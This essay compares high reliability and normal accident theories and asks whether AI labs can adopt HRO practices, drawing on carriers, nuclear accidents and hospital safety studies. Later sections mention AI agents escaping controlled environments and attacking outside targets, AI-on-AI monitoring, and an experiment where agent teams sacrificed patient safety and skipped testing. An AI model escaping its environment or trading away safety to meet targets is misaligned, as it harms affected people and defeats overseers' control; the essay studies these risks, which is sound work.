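# High reliability organization theory as a model for AI labs

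## What high reliability theory claims and how normal accident theory answers

A high reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would lead one to expect. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids are the usual examples. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organizations in the 1980s, and high reliability theory grew out of their attempt to explain how these organizations avoid serious accidents. Hospitals and wildfire services have since borrowed its ideas, and in 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that high-stakes artificial intelligence needs HROs too.

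High reliability theory has a rival, normal accident theory, which holds that some technologies will sooner or later produce a serious accident however well people run them. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who calls high reliability theory optimistic and normal accident theory "much more pessimistic." An optimist who worries about a dangerous technology will therefore work on the organization that runs it, while a pessimist will want to redesign the technology or give it up.

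### Perrow and Three Mile Island

The pessimistic theory, normal accident theory, came first. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted hazardous systems by two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm another has a lot of it, because a broken heat exchanger disrupts both steps and operators see the two sets of symptoms mixed together. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, which lets a failure spread before anyone can intervene. The steps in a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed or reordered, and spare people and supplies are scarce.

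The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow classes a nuclear plant as both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since nobody can contain a break but everybody understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a bad decision can wait for correction. Perrow's chart puts research and development firms in the same group as universities. The post office is simple and loosely coupled. Perrow expected system accidents, which he also called normal accidents, only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where the system's structure makes them unavoidable in the long run. He did not use "normal" to mean frequent, and he thought most accidents, even in nuclear plants, were ordinary component failures that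 somebody could have prevented.

His model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Ohio University's *Book Review* of the 1984 book follows step by step. Perhaps a cup of water leaked through some seals in the equipment that purifies water for the steam turbine. The leak probably set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps and the flow that carried heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown this. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but its fuel kept giving off heat, as nuclear fuel does, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened. Thirteen seconds into the accident, that valve had stuck open, and a light on the control panel suggested that it had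 closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had learned. Pumps were forcing cold water into the reactor. The operators could see one tank filling towards the point where it would no longer absorb shocks in the pipes, a danger they knew well, but no instrument showed them the water level in the core, so they cut back the flow from the pumps. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits somebody who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

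Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) called the accident unpreventable, but his own account of the warnings makes that hard to accept without argument. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. Colleagues passed the memo from office to office, and one of them got an ambiguous reply about it at a water cooler. No plant received the memo until nineteen months after it was written, when the Three Mile Island accident had already happened.

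Perrow answered that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. Some of the manufacturer's own experts feared that the memo's advice would cause damage of another kind, and when the company finally sent out the new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months. This is a good answer to the charge of simple negligence, but it is weaker against the suggestion that an organization with a stronger habit of investigating small failures would have settled the question in 1977, when the evidence was fresh and the accident had not yet happened.

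Perrow based policy recommendations on this analysis, comparing systems by their potential for catastrophe and by how much society would lose without them. According to Ohio University's review, he concluded that society should tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. If the danger lies in the structure of the system, better training and more committed managers cannot remove it. He later softened his view of his main example, nuclear power, conceding in IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* that nuclear plants "could be made safer than I had thought".

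Normal accident theory also includes a claim about organizations, which is the part that high reliability researchers most needed to answer. Tight coupling requires centralized decisions, because events move fast, responses must follow a set order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Interactive complexity requires decentralized decisions, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. An organization running a system with both properties would have to centralize and decentralize at once, and Perrow saw no clear way out short of massive and costly redesign.

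### What the Berkeley group found on the flight deck

In 1984, three Berkeley academics began studying organizations that did hazardous work every day and had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, Karlene Roberts a psychologist and Gene Rochlin a physicist. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that Perrow's view looked "as well grounded in experience as in theory", but they had found three apparent exceptions: the grid of the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy carriers.

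The Berkeley group's most striking material came from aircraft carriers. The team followed two ships, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. They watched operations and talked with personnel of all ranks. One researcher tried arranging aircraft on the scale model that the crew use to plan the deck, and jammed it so badly that on the real ship an aircraft would have had to go over the side. The group studied ordinary days, whereas Perrow had worked from accident records. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits them with giving this kind of study its impetus.

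Rochlin and colleagues found that an aircraft carrier, formally a steep military hierarchy, ran as if it were fairly flat during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations immediately without asking a superior. Officers might criticize the decision afterwards, but nobody punished a sailor for a mistaken halt, and a correct one often brought public congratulations. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by continual argument and negotiation, and asked a superior to decide only when they were stuck.

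The second finding was redundancy, much of it provided by people. For each landing, the crew must set the four engines that control the arresting cables to match the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening on the same circuit as the settings went out, and experienced crew reacted almost instantly to anything that sounded wrong. By the 250,000th arrested landing on the *Enterprise*, in April 1987, crews had made about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

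The third was training, which surprised the researchers. Almost the entire crew turned over about every forty months. The ship lost a good deal of accumulated skill as a result, but nearly everyone aboard was teaching somebody and learning from somebody else, so newcomers kept questioning routines that old hands then had to defend.

All this was meant to show a way out of Perrow's dilemma. A carrier can be both centralized and decentralized because it switches between the two. Rank and written procedure govern routine work, but when the tempo rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and it moves back afterwards. "Working in Practice but Not in Theory", a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini, centres on this pattern. Long shared training keeps the arrangement working, since people who have absorbed the same procedures and priorities can act alone in compatible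 ways.

It is less clear how far this applies beyond a flight deck. Moving decisions to the person with the knowledge helps only if somebody has it. On a flight deck, a sailor can see a loose tool near a jet intake, and stopping usually makes things safer. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of local authority, but they could not see what was happening in the core, and the reactor had already shut down when the trouble got serious.

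Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Organization cannot explain the whole drop, because in the years after 1946 the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, a lens system to guide landings, and radar control of the approach. The researchers also studied only parts of organizations. *Organizing for Reliability*, in which Roberts looks back on the project, acknowledges that flight operations did not necessarily represent the whole ship, which also had to navigate, handle weapons and house six thousand people. The *Enterprise*, the ship with the million cable settings, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego in the same period.

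### Five principles of collective mindfulness

In 1999 the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, reviewed the case studies to find out what people in these organizations do from moment to moment. Their answer was collective mindfulness, a shared attention to small signs of trouble, which they divided into five principles. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarizes their paper and describes several of the practices behind the principles.

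Preoccupation with failure means treating every lapse and near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) as information about the health of the whole system. The standard example is a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft. A count of reported errors is therefore a poor measure of safety. The paper cites Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their staff felt able to speak up. Preoccupation with failure also means guarding against the complacency that comes with a good record, which is close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the *Challenger* disaster, called the normalization of deviance.

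Reluctance to simplify is the habit of continuing to consider several interpretations of a situation and double-checking a colleague's account when deferring to it would be easier. New officers and old chiefs on the carriers showed this habit when they argued, even about standard procedures. Sensitivity to operations means maintaining a shared, current picture of what is going on, as the listeners on the landing circuit did.

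The fourth principle, commitment to resilience, concerns surprises that happen anyway. People with relevant skills form an informal group, deal with the problem, and disband. To do this they must know more than their own jobs, and most officers on the carriers could take over several tasks besides their usual one. The last principle was called under-specification of structures in 1999, and Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it deference to expertise. The person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank, as when a junior sailor stopped the flight deck.

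Weick and his co-authors offered the five principles as a direct response to Perrow, who had treated complexity and coupling as facts about the technology. They argued that attentive people understand more of the complexity and loosen the coupling by interrupting a process before it gets out of control. If they are right, a system's position on Perrow's chart depends partly on who runs it. But they derived the principles by rereading existing cases, so the 1999 paper explains the record of aircraft carriers and similar organizations without adding a new test.

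### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear weapons force, which he chose because it looked like a favourable case for high reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) draws on his account of what that theory prescribes: leaders who put safety first, plenty of redundancy, a strong culture in well-practised and decentralized operations, and learning by trial and error. The nuclear commands had disciplined personnel, generous budgets, constant drills and close attention from presidents. Their safety record was also apparently excellent, with no accidental detonation. If normal accident theory could explain anything about this force, it would probably explain more about other organizations.

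Sagan searched formerly classified archives for *The limits of safety* and found a long run of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Air Force officers in Montana tampered with their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without orders from above. These were skilled people near the equipment using their own judgement under pressure, which is a virtue on the flight deck, but here they used it to remove a safeguard against unauthorized nuclear war.

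The other case is the 1968 bomber crash at Thule, Greenland, which Sagan covers in a chapter on redundancy. A B-52 carrying four thermonuclear weapons caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the American base. The bomber was circling there as a backup to monitor the base's early-warning radar, so that if communications failed, commanders could tell a broken link from a Soviet attack. If it had crashed on the base, it could have cut the link and eliminated the backup at the same time, and a detonation would have looked very much like a Soviet attack. The safety measure had thus created a new way for the accident it was meant to prevent to happen. Perrow counted this argument, that redundancy may do more harm than good, among Sagan's main additions to the theory.

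Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal accident theory, though not decisively. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the closing passage, in which Sagan judged that the military had performed with less success than people knew but "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He wrote that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence. A high reliability theorist can read the same archive as a list of errors that the system caught or survived. The fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* records both the absence of any unintended nuclear explosion so far and a long list of accidents and errors that raised the risk of one.

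La Porte replied in 1994 in "A Strawman Speaks Up", objecting that the Berkeley group had described how a few unusual organizations worked and had never promised that good design and management would prevent accidents. In a rejoinder to Perrow the same year, he and Rochlin presented the two bodies of work as complementary. The group's early writing partly supports them. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary and said they were not offering a comprehensive overview. But if the group only described success, its work gives no assurance that another organization would become safe by copying the practices.

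### Whether the two theories can be tested against each other

Accident records mostly cannot settle the main dispute between the two theories. Perrow predicted that a system accident will happen eventually, without saying when, and a low but nonzero accident rate fits both theories. Perrow's prediction is hard to refute because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future normal accident.

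A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. If the chance *p* of an accidental nuclear detonation was the same every year, the probability of getting through the 48 years from 1945 to 1993 without one is (1 − *p*)^48. This drops below 5 percent only once *p* exceeds about 6 percent, so the record rules out, at the usual standard, only yearly risks above that level. A 6 percent yearly risk would make a detonation more likely than not within twelve years. The same calculation for the million cable settings on the *Enterprise* puts an upper limit of about three in a million on the rate of errors that lose an aircraft. High reliability theory has its best evidence where the dangerous act is frequent and each failure is limited. Perrow worried most about catastrophes too rare to provide such a record.

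The two sides also disagreed about how to classify systems and accidents. The Berkeley group treated air traffic control as a success and noted that controllers keep aircraft five miles apart to stay well clear of danger. Perrow thought separation rules of this sort made the system less tightly coupled, so its safety did not contradict his theory. Rochlin and his co-authors listed Bhopal and Chernobyl among disasters that met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow later denied that either was a true system accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) blamed undefined concepts of this kind for much of the two schools' failure to engage with each other. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, suggests that the argument also lasted because such debates helped to build and hold together the research communities on either side.

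Narrower questions can be tested, such as whether a given backup prevents more accidents than it causes, or whether an organization changes what it does after a near miss. Sagan's archival evidence bears on these questions, and it is a better reason to take his book seriously than his conclusion about which school won.

A deeper problem with high reliability theory is how researchers chose its cases. Roberts proposed in 1990 that an organization counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. This is a sensible way to find places to study, but it means the researchers picked the original organizations because they had succeeded, then looked for features they shared. Organizations with the same features that later had a disaster would never have entered the sample. Perrow similarly complained that accident investigators blame the conditions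 they find at the wreck, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

Rochlin and his colleagues admitted in 1987 that comparison with other organizations was the least finished part of their research, but they did report one accidental comparison. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment, so the crew had to finish learning during a demanding exercise at sea. The ship got through the exercise after the referees had adjusted their evaluation, but the researchers judged the risk to people and equipment visibly higher. This comparison covers only one ship and relies on the observers' estimate of the risk. Still, the training changed while the kind of ship and the Navy's way of running it stayed the same, so the case is better evidence that training matters than any number of examples of well-run carriers.

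## Dietterich's argument, proposals for AI labs and the hospital precedent

Dietterich recalled in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) that his interest in high reliability organizations (HROs) began with Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018). Scharre reported that the US Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers, which carry an autonomous defence system, after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. He suggested that only an HRO could use such weapons safely. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), a three-page paper in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, Dietterich extended this suggestion to every high-stakes use of AI.

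Dietterich's argument has three premises. First, powerful technology magnifies the mistakes of the people who design and use it, as a machine gun magnifies the harm an angry man can do. Second, human organizations deploy every AI system, so the technology magnifies their failures as well as the software's. Third, research on aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids has shown how organizations can run dangerous technology without catastrophe. He concludes that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must work together as an HRO, and that only organizations that can stay highly reliable should deploy AI for such uses.

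The premise about HROs is the weakest. Dietterich mentions Perrow's theory but presents the Berkeley studies as the reply to it, and does not cite Sagan's work on nuclear weapons. If Perrow is right about some uses of AI, no organization could meet Dietterich's condition for those uses, which would amount to a ban on them.

### Three lessons and a problem with false alarms

Dietterich's first lesson is that engineers should build the five HRO principles into teams of people and AI. The AI would monitor itself, the people on its team and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models so that one model's error would not decide the outcome. To build in deference to expertise, it would also keep an estimate of its own knowledge and each person's, and pass each problem to whoever was best placed to solve it.

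Dietterich's second lesson is to keep AI out of situations where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. His example is face recognition. South Wales Police published results from 15 deployments at public events, where the system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3 percent of its alarms were false.

Dietterich calls this figure the false alarm rate, a phrase that can also mean the share of innocent people whom the system flags. That share can be tiny even when most alarms are wrong. If one face in 10,000 belongs to a wanted person, and the system finds every wanted person but also flags one innocent face in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. Police who want to miss nobody must accept weaker matches, which adds false alarms.

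A police unit at a public event might cope with the South Wales average of 179 alarms per deployment. Staff could check each alarm before anybody approached a suspect, look for patterns in the errors, and keep the list of warrants and photographs accurate. Dietterich found such an arrangement easy to imagine, though he did not know the force's actual procedures. He could not imagine one for an American officer whose body camera runs the same software during a confrontation with somebody believed to be armed. The officer has no time to check an alarm and no colleague to hand it to. In Perrow's terms, moving the software to the body camera removes the slack between an error and its consequences.

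Hospitals give a reason to doubt even the easier case. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, estimated that 85 to 99 percent of alarms from bedside devices do not signal danger, a range that includes the police figure. Staff respond by turning the volume down, resetting the limits to unsafe levels or ignoring the sound. A voluntary reporting programme recorded 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. A hospital patient's devices can sound several hundred times a day, far more often than the police system did, so the police may tire less. But requiring a human to check every alarm does not make an organization reliable if that person has learned that alarms are usually wrong.

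The same difficulty affects Dietterich's third lesson, that AI should monitor the organization for complacency, over-confidence and hubris, and have the power to halt operations, as even the most junior sailor does on an aircraft carrier. Dangerous complacency is presumably much rarer than ordinary confidence, so a detector would need to be very accurate for most of its halts to be justified, and managers would soon want a way to override it. Dietterich expected such detection to become possible as AI improved, but he did not describe how it would work.

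### From organizations that use AI to those that build it

Dietterich's examples are all organizations that deploy AI, such as police forces and navies. A frontier AI lab works at an earlier stage, developing the most capable general-purpose models. Applying his argument to labs requires the further premise that developing and testing a model is itself hazardous, whatever customers later do with it. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside adopted this premise in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which lists organizational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk and presents HROs as an example for AI developers to follow.

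By 2026 the proposals had become more specific. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors to examine whole companies, including their safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards in daily work. They argue that an audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead, because the company may run a riskier version internally or change the settings a week later. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a few weeks' audit of a single system. At the next level, auditors spend months at the company, read records of its decisions and past incidents, and interview staff in several departments to compare written policy with what people do. The two highest levels, which aim to detect deliberate deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

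An audit of this kind would serve two HRO principles. Having outsiders question the company's account of itself supports reluctance to simplify, and continuously monitoring the systems in use supports sensitivity to operations. Some evidence suggests that AI safety research lacks outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals, and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, and only one person coded the papers.

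David Robinson made a different proposal in *The Atlantic* in autumn 2026. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 of the company's product launches. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" for recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets. He wants labs to copy the careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power, so that one person's inevitable mistake does not lead to disaster. His proposal is closest to the HRO principle of commitment to resilience, because it aims to contain errors that happen anyway. Sagan criticized redundancy more than any other HRO practice, because a backup can add new ways to fail. A lab that followed Robinson's proposal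 would have to check whether its safeguards fail independently, for instance when it uses one AI model to monitor another trained on similar data.

Both proposals concern a single company. In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI firms are hostages of one another, since one reckless release puts pressure on the rest to follow, and that they could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect member plants, and it circulates reports of faults at one plant to all the others. This extends preoccupation with failure to a whole industry. It also addresses what went wrong after Davis-Besse, when a warning at one plant never reached the others. But AI labs compete for the same customers, whereas most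 of the utilities had local monopolies and so lost little by sharing their failures. A federal regulator could also close the utilities' plants.

The companies' promises are more modest. On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team and appoint an outside auditor to monitor its models' safety. Minimum standards for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges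 are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

The internal teams could improve sensitivity to operations, and the auditors could provide the second opinion that reluctance to simplify calls for. The value of that second opinion depends on how deep the audits go. An auditor hired at the end of December would not have time, before the board committees are due to meet, to complete the months-long audit that Brundage and his co-authors describe. The published commitments also don't give the teams or the auditors the power to stop a release, which deference to expertise would require.

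### Naming a safety lead for AI agents

An experiment with AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, suggests why this kind of authority matters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everybody else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

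Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams seldom tested the finished program on real data, and when they found a danger, they often treated it as somebody else's job. These differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

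Having agents review each other's work did not close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. The most reliable approach was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Naming a safety lead without the other step helped with some models but not others.

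The failure of shared responsibility conflicts with the simple view that a flight deck is safe because everyone has a duty to stop operations. But a sailor who halts a landing has recognized authority to act immediately, and other people have defined jobs in dealing with the result. All the models came from Anthropic, and on a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffused responsibility explained them less well. The result applies most directly to labs that give work to teams of agents. These teams are easier to change than human organizations, since a few lines of instructions can create a safety lead.

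### What happened when hospitals tried

Hospitals are the best test of whether an ordinary organization can deliberately adopt HRO practices, because many have tried and they count the harm they cause. Chassin and Loeb worked at the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 20,000 American health care organizations, and they thought the five principles "would be unrecognizable in an average hospital's daily work". Staff often washed their hands only about 40 percent of the times they should have. In a survey covering 1,128 hospitals, half the respondents agreed that staff felt their mistakes were held against them.

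Chassin and Loeb concluded that hospitals could not simply adopt HRO methods, and they knew of no well-documented blueprint for turning an unreliable organization into a highly reliable one. They noted that if every worker suddenly reported every unsafe condition, the hospital could not fix the problems fast enough. They proposed gradual change in leadership, safety culture and methods of improvement. An AI lab that asked its staff to report every near miss would face the same problem unless it also assigned people to investigate the reports.

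Single tools are easier to introduce, but their record is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals began using a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that when 101 hospitals adopted checklists, the rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. The Joint Commission had a three-step procedure to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part. Chassin and Loeb admitted that it had not eliminated these errors, partly because some begin when a clerk schedules the operation, before the first of the three steps. None of this is evidence about HRO programmes, which try to change how a whole hospital notices and handles trouble. A lab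 could likewise benefit from a release checklist without becoming an HRO.

In 2019 the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which reviews research for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), found that serious safety events had fallen by 55 to 100 percent after the four most comprehensive hospital programmes. It rated the strength of the evidence as low because only one study of fair quality supported each programme. None of the studies followed a comparison group over the same period, so the hospitals might have improved without the programmes. The programmes were also expensive. One children's hospital increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 and its budget for them from $690,000 to $3.3 million in five years.

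*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies published between 2016 and 2025, whose results on serious harm are mixed. In a network of 32 children's hospitals, serious safety events fell by 32 percent between 2012 and 2015, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days, but this study also had no comparison group. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 25 children's hospitals that found no significant link between a hospital's overall HRO score and harm to patients. Hospitals with a higher score for safety culture had less harm, but a survey at one point in time cannot show whether one caused the other.

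The VA ran its own three-year pilot at the Truman hospital in Missouri, described in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022). Reports of non-serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, and reports of potentially serious events fell from 104 to 42. Serious events did not change significantly, although the discussion in the review by Morales and colleagues wrongly lists Truman among the places where they fell. A pilot at one hospital was unlikely to show whether the program reduces serious events. At the children's hospitals' starting rate, a hospital with 200 inpatients would have five or six serious events a year, and cutting them by a third would prevent about two, too few to distinguish from chance.

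The best comparison so far, also in the review, is a 2025 study by Sawyer and colleagues of the first 18 VA facilities to begin the national programme and 121 others. Staff at the 18 reported larger improvements in teamwork and in openness about errors, and filed more safety reports. But serious safety events did not differ significantly between the groups, and less serious adverse events rose slightly at the 18 while they fell elsewhere. Better reporting might explain that rise. The VA had also picked the 18 for their readiness, including good safety performance. That should have helped the programme succeed, but it also left less harm to prevent. A separate study of 124 VA facilities, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation*, found no significant link between the programme and injuries to staff who move patients.

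Hospitals as a whole still have a far worse safety record than the aircraft carriers. In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates and colleagues (2023) reviewed 2,809 admissions to eleven Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found at least one adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions and a preventable one in 6.8 percent. The figures do not separate hospitals with HRO programmes from those without, so they do not measure the programmes' effect, but they show how much harm remained after two decades of work on patient safety.

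Together, the hospital studies suggest that a determined organization can get its staff to report more and to feel safer doing so, but nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that an HRO programme reduces the most serious harm. AI labs would find this even harder to show, because there are only a few of them and the accidents they most want to prevent should be much rarer than serious harm in a hospital.

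In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to the idea of installing a safety culture. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system. In their view, a culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power, and it can make raising a concern acceptable without making anybody act on it. Appointing an official critic does not solve this. In experiments on teams, a designated devil's advocate has had little effect when colleagues see the role as a formality, and a critic without independence, information or influence may only make the organization look careful. Kroll and his colleagues think it matters most whether the organization has agreed in advance that a given kind of concern will stop the work, or will argue about it again each time.

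## Whether AI development is a hazard that organizations can master

An organization that has agreed on when to stop work must still notice trouble in time. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at Copenhagen University, doubted that people who run AI systems could count on doing so. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), he grouped many AI systems with nuclear plants as what Perrow called complex and tightly coupled technologies, and thought they might be even more prone to normal accidents.

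Maas called AI systems complex mainly because they are opaque. Engineers cannot predict everything a neural network will do, or simulate every real situation. After a failure, they may be unable to tell whether a sensor, the training data, a hostile input or a virus caused it. They may also miss near misses, because nobody knows what one would look like in such a system. This is a serious problem for any HRO programme, because staff have to recognize a near miss before they can report it.

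Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add a more recent reason: developers can't easily forecast which abilities a language model will gain from more data and computing power, even though its average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve. GPT-3, for example, turned out to be able to pick up a new task from a few demonstrations, which similar but smaller models could not do.

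Tight coupling comes from speed and from connections to other systems. In financial trading or cyber defence, AI systems can react to each other faster than a human supervisor can intervene. Maas shared Sagan's worry about extra safeguards and added that they may make operators too trusting. Semi-autonomous Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and Maas suggested that operators can approve a machine's mistaken requests out of habit.

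The people in charge also have objectives besides safety. A developer with a software deadline has little reason to report an anomaly that seems trivial, and a company may hide an incident because the details would reveal how its system works. A race between labs adds pressure to release systems with less testing, even when everyone involved wants them to be safe.

Maas allowed for exceptions. When a court uses an algorithm to advise on sentences, people act on the output slowly enough to look for errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and therefore a reason to share lessons. He also thought AI was easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. Its users could connect it to fewer other systems, slow it down, limit its autonomy outside the settings it was built for, or run several different designs so that one flaw would not affect them all. Maas called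 these suggestions largely speculative, and most would reduce some of the speed or convenience that made users want AI.

His argument concerns AI systems in use and does not automatically apply to the companies that build them. Perrow classed research and development firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled. A lab that spends months training a model and can postpone its release fits that description, but it fits less well once it lets AI agents write and run code in its own systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must first describe the interactions in it.

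*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) rates a system by how soon its output takes effect, how much of its inner state operators can observe, how often someone checks it, and how easily that person can correct a fault. It also rates the system's coupling, complexity and "knowledge gap", the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. By these measures, a coding agent whose changes wait a day for human review is safer than the same agent with permission to install them itself. Either agent becomes harder to correct as the company comes to depend on it.

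Their guide follows earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues in applying the two theories to different periods in an organization's life. High reliability theory describes the period when trained staff follow sound procedures. Over the years, people find quicker ways to do things and drift away from the written rules. This does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again and they no longer can. Normal accident theory describes what happens from then on. This account explains both sets of cases, but it also makes high reliability theory harder to refute, because its defenders can say that any organization that has a disaster had already stopped being an HRO.

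### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought both schools had confused reliability with safety. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and her colleagues defined reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning people who live nearby. A plant that nobody ever builds is perfectly safe but unreliable, because it produces nothing.

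Their best example is the *Mars Polar Lander*, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all worked correctly. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact, so a spare set of either would not have helped.

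Kroll and colleagues find the same confusion of reliability with safety in AI, where developers present many methods as safety work even though these methods only improve how well a system functions. A model that does exactly what users ask is reliable, but it would also assist a user who asked for help with a weapon. Refusing every request would prevent that harm but make the model useless.

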